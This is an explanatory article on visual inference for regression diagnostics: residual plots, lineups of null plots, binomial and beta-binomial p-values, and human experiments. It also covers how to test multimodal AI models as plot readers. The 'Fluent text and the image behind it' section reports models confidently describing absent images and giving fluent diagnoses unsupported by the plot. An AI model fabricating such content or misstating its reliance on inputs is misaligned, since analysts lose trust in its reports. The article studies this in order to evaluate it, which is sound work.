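# Testing whether multimodal AI models can diagnose statistical models from plots

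## Diagnostic plots, null plots and lineups

A statistical model is a set of assumptions about how data arise, and fitting one to data leaves some of the variation unexplained. Analysts plot this unexplained variation to check whether the assumptions hold, and such a plot is called a diagnostic plot. Reading one takes practice because pure noise often seems to have a pattern. Some analysts now use multimodal models, general AI models that take images as well as text and answer in text, to read these plots.

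Penn State's *SLR Model Assumptions*, an online lesson on regression, includes an example in which a laboratory measured the groove depth left on a tyre after various mileages and fitted a straight line to the results. Mileage accounts for about 95% of the variation in groove depth, but the plot of the residuals (measured depth minus fitted depth) shows that the line misses a curve in the data. The points lie above zero at low mileage, below zero in the middle and above zero again at high mileage.

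Suppose two readers comment on this plot. One reports that the points follow a curve, so a straight line is the wrong shape for how tread wears down. The other reports that the points stay close to zero for new tyres and scatter more widely as the mileage grows, presumably because worn tread is harder to measure. The second report uses the right vocabulary and gives a sensible physical explanation, but it describes a widening that isn't in the plot. Anyone who had only the two reports would struggle to tell which reader had looked at the plot.

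In a lineup test, an observer views the real plot mixed in with plots simulated from a correct statistical model and tries to pick the odd one out. Such tests might show whether a multimodal model is detecting a faulty statistical model or inventing a plausible diagnosis.

### Fitted values and residuals

Linear regression predicts one quantity, the response, from one or more others, the predictors. With a single predictor, the result is a straight line. The usual method, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the data points. In the Penn State lesson's six-point example, the least-squares line is 6 + 3x.

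| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed y | 10 | 13 | 7 | 22 | 28 | 19 |
| Fitted value (6 + 3x) | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Residual | 1 | 1 | −8 | 4 | 7 | −5 |

The fitted value is what the line predicts, and the residual is the observed value minus the fitted value. At x = 3 the line predicts 15, the observation is 7, and the residual is −8. The six residuals add up to zero, as they always do when least squares fits the line's intercept. Least squares also removes any straight-line trend between the residuals and x, so any pattern left in the residuals is one that a straight line could not capture.

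The fitted model is the line together with its assumptions. It assumes that the average response follows a straight line, and that the errors, the deviations of the observations from the true line, are independent, equally variable everywhere and normal (they follow the bell curve). Analysts can't observe the errors because they don't know the true line, so they use the residuals instead. The most common diagnostic plot puts the residuals on the vertical axis and the fitted values on the horizontal axis. If the assumptions hold, the points form a shapeless horizontal band around zero.

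### What misspecification looks like

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumptions of the fitted model and the process that produced the data. The tyre plot shows one example, in which the model omits a curve. Fitting a straight line to curved data removes the linear trend but leaves the curve in the residuals. Omitting a more complicated term leaves a more complicated pattern, such as the S-shaped residuals from a missing cubic term in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024). The usual remedy is to add the missing term or transform a variable.

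Unequal variance, or heteroskedasticity, shows in the spread of the points but does not necessarily affect their average height. Penn State's example uses the activity of 23 plutonium samples to predict the rate at which a detector counts alpha particles. The count rate rises in a straight line with activity but also becomes more erratic, so the residuals fan out from left to right. The fan can also open the other way, or the points can form a butterfly, narrow in the middle and wide at both ends. The fitted line may still be in the right place, but the analyst's estimate of its uncertainty becomes less reliable.

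Non-normal errors are hard to see in a plot of residuals against fitted values, so analysts check for them with a quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot. They sort the residuals from smallest to largest and plot each against the value expected at that rank under a normal distribution. Normal residuals fall close to a straight diagonal. If the residuals have a long tail on the high side only, the points bend upwards away from the diagonal at both ends. If both tails are too long, the lowest points fall below the diagonal and the highest rise above it. In University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Diagnostic Plots for Linear Regression Analysis*, Bommae Kim tells readers that the points will never be perfectly straight and that they have to judge the plot for themselves.

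These kinds of misspecification can look alike in a plot. For instance, a model that omits a curved relationship can appear to have unequal variance. It is therefore easier to notice that something is wrong with a fitted model than to identify the problem.

### Why a single plot misleads

A Penn State instructor reports that students new to residual plots treat every twist as a sign of trouble, and compares the habit to finding animals in clouds. The lesson illustrates this with a histogram of 20 values from a normal distribution. The histogram appears to have two humps, but the second disappears when the boundaries between the bars are moved.

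Skewed predictors, like small samples, can make a correct model's residual plot look as if something is wrong. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) opens with a residual plot whose points form a triangle pointing left. By the rules above, this shape indicates unequal variance, but the researchers simulated the data and know that the fitted model is correct. The triangle appears because the predictors have a skewed distribution, with most observations at one end of the range and only a few towards the other.

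Crowding produces a triangle because a large group of residuals spans a wider range than a small group, even when all the residuals have the same variance. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, and a hundred span about 5. The band of residuals therefore looks thinner where there are fewer observations.

The triangle is really there, and an observer who describes it has read the image correctly. The mistake is to infer from it that the fitted model has a fault. A numerical test does not necessarily settle the matter either. The Breusch-Pagan test, a standard check for unequal variance, narrowly rejects this fitted model even though the model is correct. The same test does not reject the model behind a similar harmless plot in *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2026). How striking a shape looks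 is also a poor guide to whether it matters. In that paper's regression of cars' fuel economy on horsepower, the data set is small and the plot has only a hint of a bend, but the bend is most likely real.

A reader who sees only one plot has nothing to compare it with. It would help to know how the plot would look, with the same predictors and number of observations, if the fitted model were correct.

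### Null plots and the lineup

A null plot is a diagnostic plot drawn from data simulated as if the fitted model were correct. It is compared with the same kind of plot drawn from the real data, called the data plot. A lineup is a set of panels, usually 20, with the data plot placed at random among null plots, much as a police lineup places a suspect among people known to be innocent.

In the University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Model Assumptions with Lineup Plots*, the consultant Clay Ford predicts the prestige of 45 American occupations in 1950 from their income, education and type. Most residuals lie between −10 and 10, but two exceed 20, and the same two occupations stray from the diagonal of the Q-Q plot. The following lineup is used to judge whether this is cause for concern.

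1. Fit the regression, and compute its residuals and their estimated standard deviation, here 9.744.
2. Draw 45 random values from a normal distribution with mean zero and that standard deviation. These are null residuals. Repeat until there are 19 sets.
3. Plot each set against the original fitted values, in exactly the format of the data plot.
4. Put the data plot in a random position among the 19 null plots.
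5. Show all 20 panels to an observer who has not seen the data plot, and ask which one differs most from the rest.
6. Reveal the position.

The data plot is panel 10 in Ford's lineup of residual plots and panel 18 in his lineup of Q-Q plots. Both blend in well enough that he considers the assumptions of equal variance and normality probably safe. The two large residuals that looked alarming when the plot was viewed alone look ordinary among 19 plots generated to satisfy the assumptions.

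The third step controls for the triangle. Every panel uses the original fitted values, so observations crowd at the same end in all 20, and each panel tends to show a triangle. The observer no longer has to know about skewed predictors or the narrower span of small samples. The data plot will stand out only if it shows a departure that the null plots lack.

Real residuals sum to zero and have no linear trend against the predictors, but plain random draws usually violate both conditions slightly, so a null plot made from them can tilt a little where a data plot cannot. Ford describes a remedy, which is the default in the software he uses. It regresses fresh random numbers on the original predictors and rescales the residuals so that their sum of squares equals that of the real residuals. The resulting null residuals obey the same constraints as the real ones.

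If the fitted model is correct, the data plot is the same kind of plot as the other 19 panels, and an observer has a one in 20 chance of choosing it. A correct choice is therefore evidence of misspecification. Researchers can express the strength of that evidence as a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the fitted model is correct. A wrong choice is harder to interpret, because the fault may be too faint for that observer to see. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) points out that researchers can also ask observers which feature of the display led them to choose a panel, information that a classical test does not provide.

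### Fluent text and the image behind it

When a person points to a panel, we can assume they looked at it, but we can be less sure that a multimodal model's answer depends on the image. The model converts the image into numbers, combines them with the words of the question, and generates an answer piece by piece, where each piece is a likely continuation of what came before. The question alone often makes some answers likely. For example, a model asked what is wrong with a residual plot can write a competent paragraph about unequal variance without using the plot.

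In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading multimodal models of late 2025 questions about images without supplying the images. The models commonly described the missing images in detail and without expressing doubt, and the researchers saw no notable difference between these descriptions and those the models wrote when given an image. On medical questions, the imagined images were skewed towards disease.

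Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. Training penalises a model according to how improbable it made the correct answer. On that measure, the best possible model that ignores the image does worse than the best possible model that uses it by exactly the amount of information that the image adds once the question is known:

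$$I(A;V\mid Q) = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V)$$

Here A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, and H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If 95% of the residual plots in a hypothetical training set had the answer "unequal variance" and 5% had "missing curve", a model that ignored the plots and always predicted those probabilities would have an average loss of about 0.29 bits per answer. Reading every plot perfectly could reduce the loss by no more than that. If the two answers were equally common, the loss from ignoring the plots would be 1 bit. Ahmed and colleagues add that images enter training collections because they show something noteworthy. Teaching material on regression probably has the same bias, because authors tend to print a residual plot when it shows a fault. If so, a model that relies on its expectations will tend to report a fault.

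Asking the model whether it used the image does not help much. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) had models predict whether a missing input would change their answer, then supplied the input. Answers changed far more often than the models had predicted. Drawing on earlier studies, including one by Asadi and colleagues, the researchers also conclude that a fluent explanation is not sufficient evidence that the answer depended on the image. Multimodal models may still be able to read plots, but it is hard to know whether they did so for a given diagnosis. Couch and Altman (2026) report in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* that models misdescribed plots with surprising content in 2025 but had become much better at interpreting them by June 2026.

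Detection is a choice or diagnosis that depends on evidence of misspecification in the image. If the bend is removed from the tyre plot and nothing else changes, an observer who had detected the curve will stop reporting it. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, defines confabulation as a phenomenon in which AI systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content", including output that diverges from the input. For a diagnostic plot, this means confidently reporting a pattern or cause that the image does not support. In the tyre example, the reported widening scatter is a confabulated pattern, and the claim that worn tread was hard to measure is a confabulated cause.

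A model can also give the correct diagnosis without detecting anything in the plot. The tyre data are teaching material, and a multimodal model trained on them could report the curve from memory even if the image were blank. Grading the answer as right or wrong would not reveal this. A lineup makes that shortcut much less useful, because an observer who knows that tread wears along a curve must still find which of 20 panels shows it. The lineup does not verify the explanation given with the choice, so an observer may pick the right panel because of its bend and still make up the reason for the bend.

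## What a correct choice from a lineup shows

In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (2009), Buja, Cook and colleagues explained why a correct choice from a lineup counts as evidence by matching each part of an ordinary hypothesis test to something analysts do with plots. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook refined the terms in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (2013) so that they could compare lineups directly with conventional tests.

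### The plot as a test statistic

An ordinary test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the fitted model is correct. The analyst computes a test statistic, a number that tends to be large when the hypothesis is false, and compares it with its reference distribution, the values it would take across many data sets generated under the hypothesis. If the statistic is larger than nearly all of those values, the analyst rejects the hypothesis. In a lineup, the data plot replaces the test statistic, the null plots are a sample from a reference distribution of plots, and the observer's choice replaces the comparison.

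A plot holds far more than one number, though, and Buja and colleagues treat it as a collection of test statistics, one for each feature a viewer might notice, such as a bend, a fan, a gap or a stray point. Nobody can list these features in advance, which would normally make a test invalid. For example, an analyst who notices two clusters in a plot and then tests for two clusters on the same data will get a p-value that is much too small, because the calculation doesn't account for all the other patterns the analyst could have noticed.

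A lineup avoids the problem because the same features can mislead the observer in every panel. If the fitted model is correct, eye-catching stray points will appear by chance in a null plot about as often as in the data plot. The error rate of one in 20 therefore covers every feature at once, including those that nobody thought of, which is why Li and colleagues call the lineup an omnibus test. However, a correct choice counts against the fitted model as a whole and does not identify the fault. Conventional tests are also less specific than their names suggest. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the Breusch-Pagan test for unequal variance firmly rejects a fitted model whose actual fault is a missing curve.

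The error rate also holds for an observer with no skill. Because the position of the data plot is random, someone who answers "panel 7" to every lineup will be right one time in 20, and so will a multimodal model that ignores the image. The lineup is therefore a safe test of the fitted model regardless of the observer, but one correct choice is very little evidence of the observer's skill.

### Where the null plots come from

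"The fitted model is correct" does not specify a single distribution to simulate from, because the true line and error spread are unknown. Buja and colleagues describe three ways to handle this. The simplest is to simulate new responses from the fitted line and the estimated error spread, refit the model to them, and plot the new residuals. A Bayesian version first draws the line and the spread from the range of values that the data support, then simulates from those. The most exact method holds fixed the information in the data about the unknown quantities and randomizes only the rest.

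For linear regression with normal errors, the exact method is residual rotation, the remedy for tilting null plots that Clay Ford describes. Think of the *n* residuals as a single arrow in a space of *n* dimensions. Least squares confines the arrow to the directions in which the residuals sum to zero and have no linear trend against the predictors. If the fitted model is correct, all of these directions are equally likely, and only the arrow's length depends on how variable the errors are. Rotation keeps the length and draws a new direction:

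$$e^{*} = \frac{\lVert e \rVert}{\lVert Rz \rVert}\,Rz$$

Here *e* contains the real residuals, *z* contains *n* fresh draws from a standard normal distribution, *R* means regressing on the predictors and keeping the residuals, and the double bars denote length. The true line and the true error spread do not appear in the formula, so the chance of one in 20 is exact. With plain random draws the chance is not exact, because an observer who picks the most tilted panel will never choose the data plot, and one who picks the flattest will choose it too often.

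More complicated models usually need the plug-in method, and the refitting matters there because fitting can itself create patterns. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, Loy, Hofmann and Cook study models in which each group, such as a school, can have its own intercept or slope. Residual plots from these models often seem to show unequal variance only because some groups are small. Null plots made with the same fitting show the same false pattern, so it no longer helps identify the real plot.

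Cook (2015), in *Data Visualization*, describes an analysis that created the pattern it found. The data recorded the activity of 40 genes in 48 wasps of four types. An algorithm searched for the two-dimensional view that best separated the types and found four neat clusters. The clusters looked just as neat when the analysts shuffled the type labels at random and repeated the search, because with so many variables and so few wasps, some view will separate almost any grouping.

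If the null is badly chosen, a correct choice is easy and reveals almost nothing useful. Buja and colleagues cite an example from the statistician P. L. Davies, in which a boxplot of real data blends in among 19 boxplots simulated from a gamma distribution, which has a skewed bell shape, but stands out when one parameter changes from 1.2 to 1.4. An observer who picks it out in the second case has detected a wrong parameter value, but a gamma distribution may still fit the data well. In their own lineup of restaurant tips, the null plots come from a normal distribution, while the real histogram is skewed and has peaks at whole and half dollars, so hardly anyone could miss it. Residual plots can have the same problem. If a laboratory rounds its measurements and the simulation does not, the real residuals can fall into faint parallel stripes that make the data plot recognizable, whether or not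 the fitted line is the right shape.

A correct choice therefore rejects the particular process that generated the null plots. Loy, Hofmann and Cook show this with exam results from 65 London schools. They drew a line for each school relating its pupils' exam scores to an earlier reading test, and simulated the null plots from a model in which every school has the same slope. Of 73 people, 11 picked the data plot, compared with the three or four expected from guessing. They then let the slopes vary between schools, simulated new null plots and showed them with the same data to 64 other people, none of whom picked the data plot.

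### Counting the choices

With a single observer and 20 panels, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. More observers can reduce it. If *K* observers choose independently from *m* panels and the fitted model is correct, each has a chance of 1/*m* of choosing the data plot, and the number who do so, *X*, follows a binomial distribution. The p-value for *x* correct choices is the probability of getting at least that many:

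$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{i=x}^{K} \binom{K}{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{K-i}$$

If five observers each guess which of 20 panels shows the data, the chance that none is correct is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 0.774, and the chance that exactly one is correct is 0.204. The chance of two or more correct choices is 0.023, and the chance of three or more is 0.0012. Two correct choices out of five are therefore enough to reject the fitted model at the usual 5% level. One correct choice is not enough, because at least one of five guessers will be correct 23% of the time.

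This calculation assumes that the observers choose independently, which is wrong when all five view the same lineup. Suppose that one panel has a conspicuous stray point by chance. Most observers will choose that panel, and if the fitted model is correct, there is a one in 20 chance that it is the data plot. The average number of correct choices is the same as if the observers chose independently, but usually none of them is correct and occasionally four or five are. Under the binomial formula, four or five correct choices would be almost impossible.

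Vanderplas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, allow for this by giving the panels unequal appeal. Each panel has its own probability of attracting a choice, and these probabilities themselves vary at random from lineup to lineup, following a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for sets of proportions that add up to one. A single number, α, controls how unequal they are. When α is large, all panels are about equally appealing and the binomial formula returns. When α is close to zero, one panel attracts nearly everybody. As Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, note, the count of correct choices then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which gives a p-value of

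$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{i=x}^{K} \binom{K}{i}\,\frac{B\big(i+\alpha,\;K-i+(m-1)\alpha\big)}{B\big(\alpha,\;(m-1)\alpha\big)}$$

where *B* is the beta function. The meaning of α is easier to grasp through agreement. If every panel is a null plot, two observers choose the same one with probability (1 + α)/(1 + *m*α). For 20 panels, that is 37% when α is 0.1 and 84% when α is 0.01, compared with 5% for independent guessers. The table gives the resulting p-values for five observers of one 20-panel lineup.

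| Observers choosing the data plot | Independent | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.067 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.056 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.004 | 0.035 |

Even moderate agreement raises the p-values substantially. When α is 0.1, two correct choices out of five are no longer significant at the 5% level, and the p-value for five out of five is about 13,000 times what the binomial formula gives. The effect also appears in real responses to the London schools lineup, where 11 of 73 choices were correct. The binomial formula gives a p-value of about 0.001, but Loy, Hofmann and Cook report 0.017 using an earlier correction for dependence.

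Researchers have to estimate α, which depends on the kind of plot and on how the null plots were made. They can estimate it from the wrong choices. α is large if 30 people spread their choices over most of the null plots, and small if they all choose the same two or three. To estimate α, Li and colleagues collected 720 responses to 36 lineups that contained only null plots.

### Five runs of one multimodal model

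Five runs of a multimodal model on the same lineup should not be counted as five independent observers, because they use the same trained network on the same image and differ only through the randomness in how the model generates text. If a stray point in one null plot leads the model to choose that plot, it will probably do so in every run. In the extreme case where all the runs agree, α is effectively zero, and five correct choices out of five have a p-value of 0.05, the same as one correct choice. The agreement then shows that the model is consistent, but adds no evidence that the real plot differs from the null plots.

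Several multimodal models make a better group of observers, though they may have similar biases because they were trained on similar data. Researchers can measure this similarity by giving the models lineups that contain only null plots, counting how often two models choose the same plot, and using the agreement formula to estimate α.

Drawing new null plots for each run helps only partly, because the data set stays the same, and if it happens to look odd, it will look odd in every lineup. An observer who always picks the panel that scores highest on some fixed criterion, such as curvature, will choose the data plot in five lineups with fresh null plots only if it scores higher than all 95 null plots. If the fitted model is correct, the probability of this is one in 96, or about 0.01, whereas the binomial formula would give 0.0000003. *vinference*, a software package by Heike Hofmann, one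 of the developers of the lineup method, therefore distinguishes three designs: a new data set for each evaluation, the same data set with new null plots, and the same lineup throughout.

An analyst checking one regression wants to know whether its data depart from the null, but someone deciding whether to trust a multimodal model with such checks needs to know how often it finds real faults. Measuring that takes many lineups, each with its own simulated data and a fault that the researchers put there, because repeated runs on a single lineup can't show it. The lineups are then independent, so the binomial formula applies even though the observer is always the same. Ten correct choices in 30 such lineups would have a p-value of about one in a million, which is very strong evidence that the model does better than guessing, though it wouldn't show which of the ten choices were lucky.

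In this design the lineup is the unit of evidence. Running the model five times on each of 30 lineups yields 150 answers but still only 30 lineups. If the model finds the data plot a third of the time, the standard error with 30 lineups is about nine percentage points. Treating the 150 answers as independent would reduce it to about four, but if the runs always agree, the repeats add no real precision. Repeated runs are still useful for showing how stable the answers are, but researchers should combine them into one score per lineup before calculating anything else.

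The strength of the evidence from a single correct choice also depends on the observer's success rate. Suppose a multimodal model finds the data plot in 60% of lineups where the fitted model omits a curve of a certain strength. In a new lineup, it is 12 times as likely to pick the data plot if the fitted model has this fault as if the fitted model is correct (0.60 against 0.05). A multimodal model with a 10% success rate is only twice as likely to do so, although the p-value is 0.05 in both cases.

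Both calculations assume that the observer has never seen the data. Buja and colleagues allow analysts to run a lineup on themselves only once, because afterwards they may recognize the data plot by its quirks even if the fitted model is correct. A multimodal model has no memory of the last lineup when it starts a new conversation, but a famous data set may have appeared many times in its training data. Using newly simulated data avoids this problem.

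### Power and the luck of the draw

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a fitted model that is wrong. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) bases the power of a lineup on the probability that a given observer picks the data plot, which depends on the strength of the signal and the observer's visual ability. With one observer, that probability is the power. With five independent observers and a threshold of two correct choices, the power is 81% if each observer succeeds half the time and 47% if each succeeds 30% of the time. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, add that combining several people's choices makes the estimate of significance more stable. Running one multimodal model several times adds little power or stability.

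The data also limit a lineup's power. Buja and colleagues made two lineups from the daily returns of shares in the bank HSBC, shuffling the order of the days to make the null plots. They expect readers to struggle with the lineup for 2005, because the year was calm and shuffling the days barely changes the plot. The lineup for 1998 to 2005 includes two bursts of volatility, around the Russian default and the attacks of September 2001, which make the real series much easier to find. Failing to find the 2005 series would therefore be weak evidence that a reader is bad at reading plots.

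Even an ideal observer will often miss a moderate departure because a null plot happens to look more extreme. A conventional test compares its statistic with a complete reference distribution, whereas a lineup contains only 19 examples from it. Suppose a conventional test would reject a data set at exactly the 5% level, and an ideal observer responds to the same feature as the test. The observer will choose the data plot only if all 19 null plots are less extreme, which has a probability of 0.95 to the 19th power, or 38%. For a data set at the 1% level, the probability is 83%.

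Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read From Data Plots*, try to measure this luck before anyone looks at the lineup. Their simplest metric lays a grid over two panels, counts the points in each cell, and adds up the squared differences between the counts:

$$d^{2}(X,Y)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\big(C_X(i,j)-C_Y(i,j)\big)^{2}$$

where *C* is the number of points in a cell, and *X* and *Y* are the data behind the two panels. They average the distances from the data plot to the null plots, and do the same for each null plot in turn. If the data plot's average is well above all the others, the lineup should be easy. If some null plot is just as far from its neighbours, the lineup should be hard.

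The metric changes with the number of cells in the grid, and it gives equal weight to differences that people care about and differences they ignore. The researchers soon found that different plots and questions need different metrics. When the question is which panel has the steepest slope, for example, a sensible metric compares the lines fitted to the points. But even a rough measure of difficulty is useful for comparing observers. If two multimodal models see different null plots, their scores may differ because one had easier lineups. Both models should therefore see the same lineups, and enough of them for chance differences in difficulty to average out.

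An observer that gives each plot a score is not limited to 19 null plots. Li and colleagues score plots with a trained network and reject the fitted model if the data plot's score is at or above the 95th percentile of the null plots' scores. The network can score as many null plots as the analyst simulates, far more than a person or a multimodal model can compare within one image.

### Choosing a plot is choosing a test

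An observer can find only what the plot displays, so analysts use a Q-Q plot to check for non-normal errors. Buja and colleagues plot the residuals from a regression of Boston house prices in the order the districts appear in the data file. The real residuals mostly fluctuate less than the simulated ones, apart from two large excursions. The researchers suspect that districts listed close together are also geographic neighbours, and that the regression lacks some variable that neighbours share. A plot that ignored the order of the data would not show this pattern.

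Two plots of the same data can also differ in power. *Graphical Tests for Power Comparison of Competing Designs* (Hofmann, Follett and colleagues, 2012) compares two designs by showing people lineups of the same data in each. The design in which more people find the data plot is the more powerful. One example was the effect of wind direction on the time between flights at Seattle's airport. People found the data plot more often and more quickly when wind direction ran along an ordinary horizontal axis than when it was drawn on a circular chart, even though wind direction is circular. The designs that suit people may not suit multimodal models. If a multimodal model fails with one design, researchers should try another before concluding that it cannot detect the fault.

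The wording of the question also affects which plot viewers pick. Buja and colleagues drew smoothed curves of wages against work experience for three groups of men who had left high school early, and shuffled the group labels to make the null plots. Smoothed curves swing at the ends, where there are few observations, and some of the null plots swing more dramatically than the real one. The question therefore told viewers to concentrate on the areas with more data. Without that hint, many would have picked a null plot because of swings that an experienced analyst would dismiss. The prompt can steer a multimodal model in the same way, so a score applies to a particular combination of model, plot and prompt.

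### Lineups with nothing to find

Null-only lineups grew out of a procedure that Buja and colleagues call the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. An administrator shows an analyst a series of null plots and records how often the analyst reports a discovery. Every such discovery is false, so the proportion measures the analyst's tendency to see structure in noise. The analyst must not know that all the plots are null, because an analyst who knew would become complacent. Buja and colleagues therefore suggest that the administrator include the real plot with some known probability.

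If observers must choose a panel, their choices from lineups that contain only null plots show what attracts them. Over 100 such 20-panel lineups, an observer with no preference for any position would choose each one about five times. A multimodal model that chose the top-left panel 30 times would clearly favor that position. This preference would not invalidate the p-value, because the data plot is placed at random, but it would reduce the test's power if the model chose that panel whenever it was unsure.

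Lineups that contain only null plots show how readily observers claim to see a difference, provided they may also answer that no panel stands out. Long and Kay argue that lineup experiments need both these lineups and the extra answer, because otherwise it is hard to distinguish an observer who is good at spotting differences from one who is just eager to choose a panel. They reanalysed an experiment with four-panel lineups, half of which had no odd panel out. One participant named a panel in 15 of the 48 lineups that had no odd panel. Two others were about equally good at telling the two kinds of lineup apart with most of the colour schemes, but one of them was much more inclined to answer that there was no difference.

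The reasons observers give for their choices also show which features each observer tends to see in noise. A multimodal model might report unequal variance in most of the null plots it chooses. Some of those plots will have a fan shape by chance, so the model describes the plot correctly but is wrong to conclude that the variance is unequal. In others, the simulated residuals will show an even spread, and the reported fan is a confabulation. Rearranging the panels can also show whether a model is responding to the image or favoring a position. If it is responding to the image, it should choose the same plot after the plot has moved.

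## Experiments with people reading residual lineups

A lineup's design determines its false-positive rate. No formula gives its power, the chance that a person will notice a bend or a fan in the residuals, so researchers have measured it by paying members of the public to judge lineups online. The results show how strong a fault must be before people notice it and how their choices compare with conventional tests of the same data.

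### Early comparisons with conventional tests

*Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* reports three experiments with simulated data on whether a predictor belongs in a regression. Participants worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the first experiment, each panel showed two boxplots, and participants picked the panel with the biggest vertical difference between the groups. In the second, they picked the steepest slope from scatterplots with a fitted line. The third asked the same question as the second, but the researchers left out the line and contaminated the data to violate the assumptions of the conventional test. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues explain that the null plots for the slope question came from a regression without the predictor, so any slope in them was due to chance.

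With clean data, people did about as well as the t-test, the standard test for a single predictor, and had higher power when the effect was large. With contaminated data they did far better than the t-test. The paper also suggests that a few "super-visual" people can beat the conventional test.

These questions specified which feature participants should look for. Majumder and colleagues explain that this made the comparison fair, since a t-test also tests for one thing. But it means the experiments provide little evidence about whether people can find a fault that nobody has described to them.

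Majumder and colleagues later pooled ten Mechanical Turk experiments, with 2,321 participants, to see who reads lineups well. Individual skill varied a lot, but demographic differences were small. By their estimates, a young American woman with a high-school education finds the data plot in 33.5% of lineups of average difficulty, and one with a graduate degree finds it in 37.6%. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because many Indian participants took "graduate degree" to mean any university degree. Lineup difficulty matters far more. By the same estimates, the woman with a high-school education would succeed about 83% of the time on lineups one standard deviation easier than average, and about 5% of the time on lineups one standard deviation harder. Participants became faster with practice, but not more accurate.

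### Mixed-effects models

*Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* opens with four residual plots from models of grouped data. Statisticians who discussed the plots with the researchers thought any of the four could indicate a fault, but only one plot did.

Loy, Hofmann and Cook made lineups from real data sets, removed the axis labels, titles and legends, and asked Mechanical Turk participants which panel was most different and why. Each lineup tested whether the fitted model needed an additional term. One model of autistic children's social skills left out their language development at age two. Of 68 participants, 60 picked the real residuals, and over 90% said the trend set that panel apart.

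Other lineups used the London schools data. When the fitted model gave every school the same slope, only 11 of 73 people found the data plot, but a conventional likelihood-ratio test of the same question gave a p-value below 0.0001. People who cited the spread of the lines were the most likely to be right. In another lineup, which tested whether schools with higher intercepts tend to have steeper or flatter slopes, 36 of 63 people found the data plot, and the conventional p-value was 0.0041. The lineups and the conventional tests led to the same conclusion in both cases, but the lineup evidence was stronger in the second case and the conventional evidence was stronger in the first.

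### Li and colleagues' simulated faults

Experts have long advised analysts to plot their residuals even when numerical tests are available. Li and colleagues found it curious that this advice lacked evidence, and *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* compares residual plots with numerical tests on fitted models with known faults.

To simulate a missing curve, they generated data from

$$y = 1 + x + z + \varepsilon$$

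and fitted a straight line, leaving out *z*. Both *x* and *z* run from −1 to 1, and ε is normal noise. The curve *z* comes from the Hermite polynomials, a standard family whose members have more turning points as their order rises. Orders 2, 3, 6 and 18 produced a U, an S, an M and a shape that the researchers call a triple-U. They used four noise levels. At the highest, with a standard deviation of 4, the U is almost unrecognizable even with 300 observations.

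To simulate unequal variance, they omitted the curve from the data and let the variance of the noise depend on *x*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = 1 + (2-|a|)\,(x-a)^2\,b$$

Here *a* sets where the spread is smallest. The points fan out from left to right when *a* is −1, form a butterfly when it is 0, and fan out from right to left when it is 1. The strength of the fault depends on *b*, which took five values from 0.25 to 64. In a butterfly, the standard deviation at the edges is 1.2 times that in the middle for the smallest *b* and 11 times for the largest.

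The researchers also varied the number of observations (50, 100 or 300) and the distribution of the predictor (uniform, normal, skewed or discrete). The full design, given in the appendix to *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, has 192 combinations for missing curves and 180 for unequal variance. The researchers made three lineups for each combination (1,116 lineups) and added 36 lineups containing only null plots, for a total of 1,152.

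Participants came from Prolific, an online service that recruits people for research. Each judged 20 lineups, including two with obvious answers that served as attention checks. Of 454 people, 11 failed both checks, and the other 443 provided 7,974 evaluations. Participants could choose several panels or none. For any choice, they had to give a reason and rate how different the panel looked. Choosing two panels gave each half a vote, and choosing none gave every panel a twentieth of a vote.

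Eleven people judged each lineup with a uniform predictor, and five judged each of the others. The main comparison with conventional tests uses the 279 lineups with uniform predictors, which received 3,069 evaluations. For each lineup, the researchers calculated a p-value that accounts for several people viewing the same panels. The p-value depends on their estimate of how strongly people favour the same null plots, but changing that estimate by up to 50% in either direction altered few decisions.

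### Measuring the strength of a fault

A missing U and an unequal spread are different kinds of fault, so comparing their strength requires a common scale. Li and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They applied it to the distribution of residuals that the fault produces and the distribution that would hold if the fitted model were correct. For a missing curve, apart from a small correction, the effect size reduces to

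$$E \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ*ᵢ* is the average residual that the missing curve leaves at observation *i*. The effect size grows with the curve and with the number of observations, and shrinks as the noise increases.

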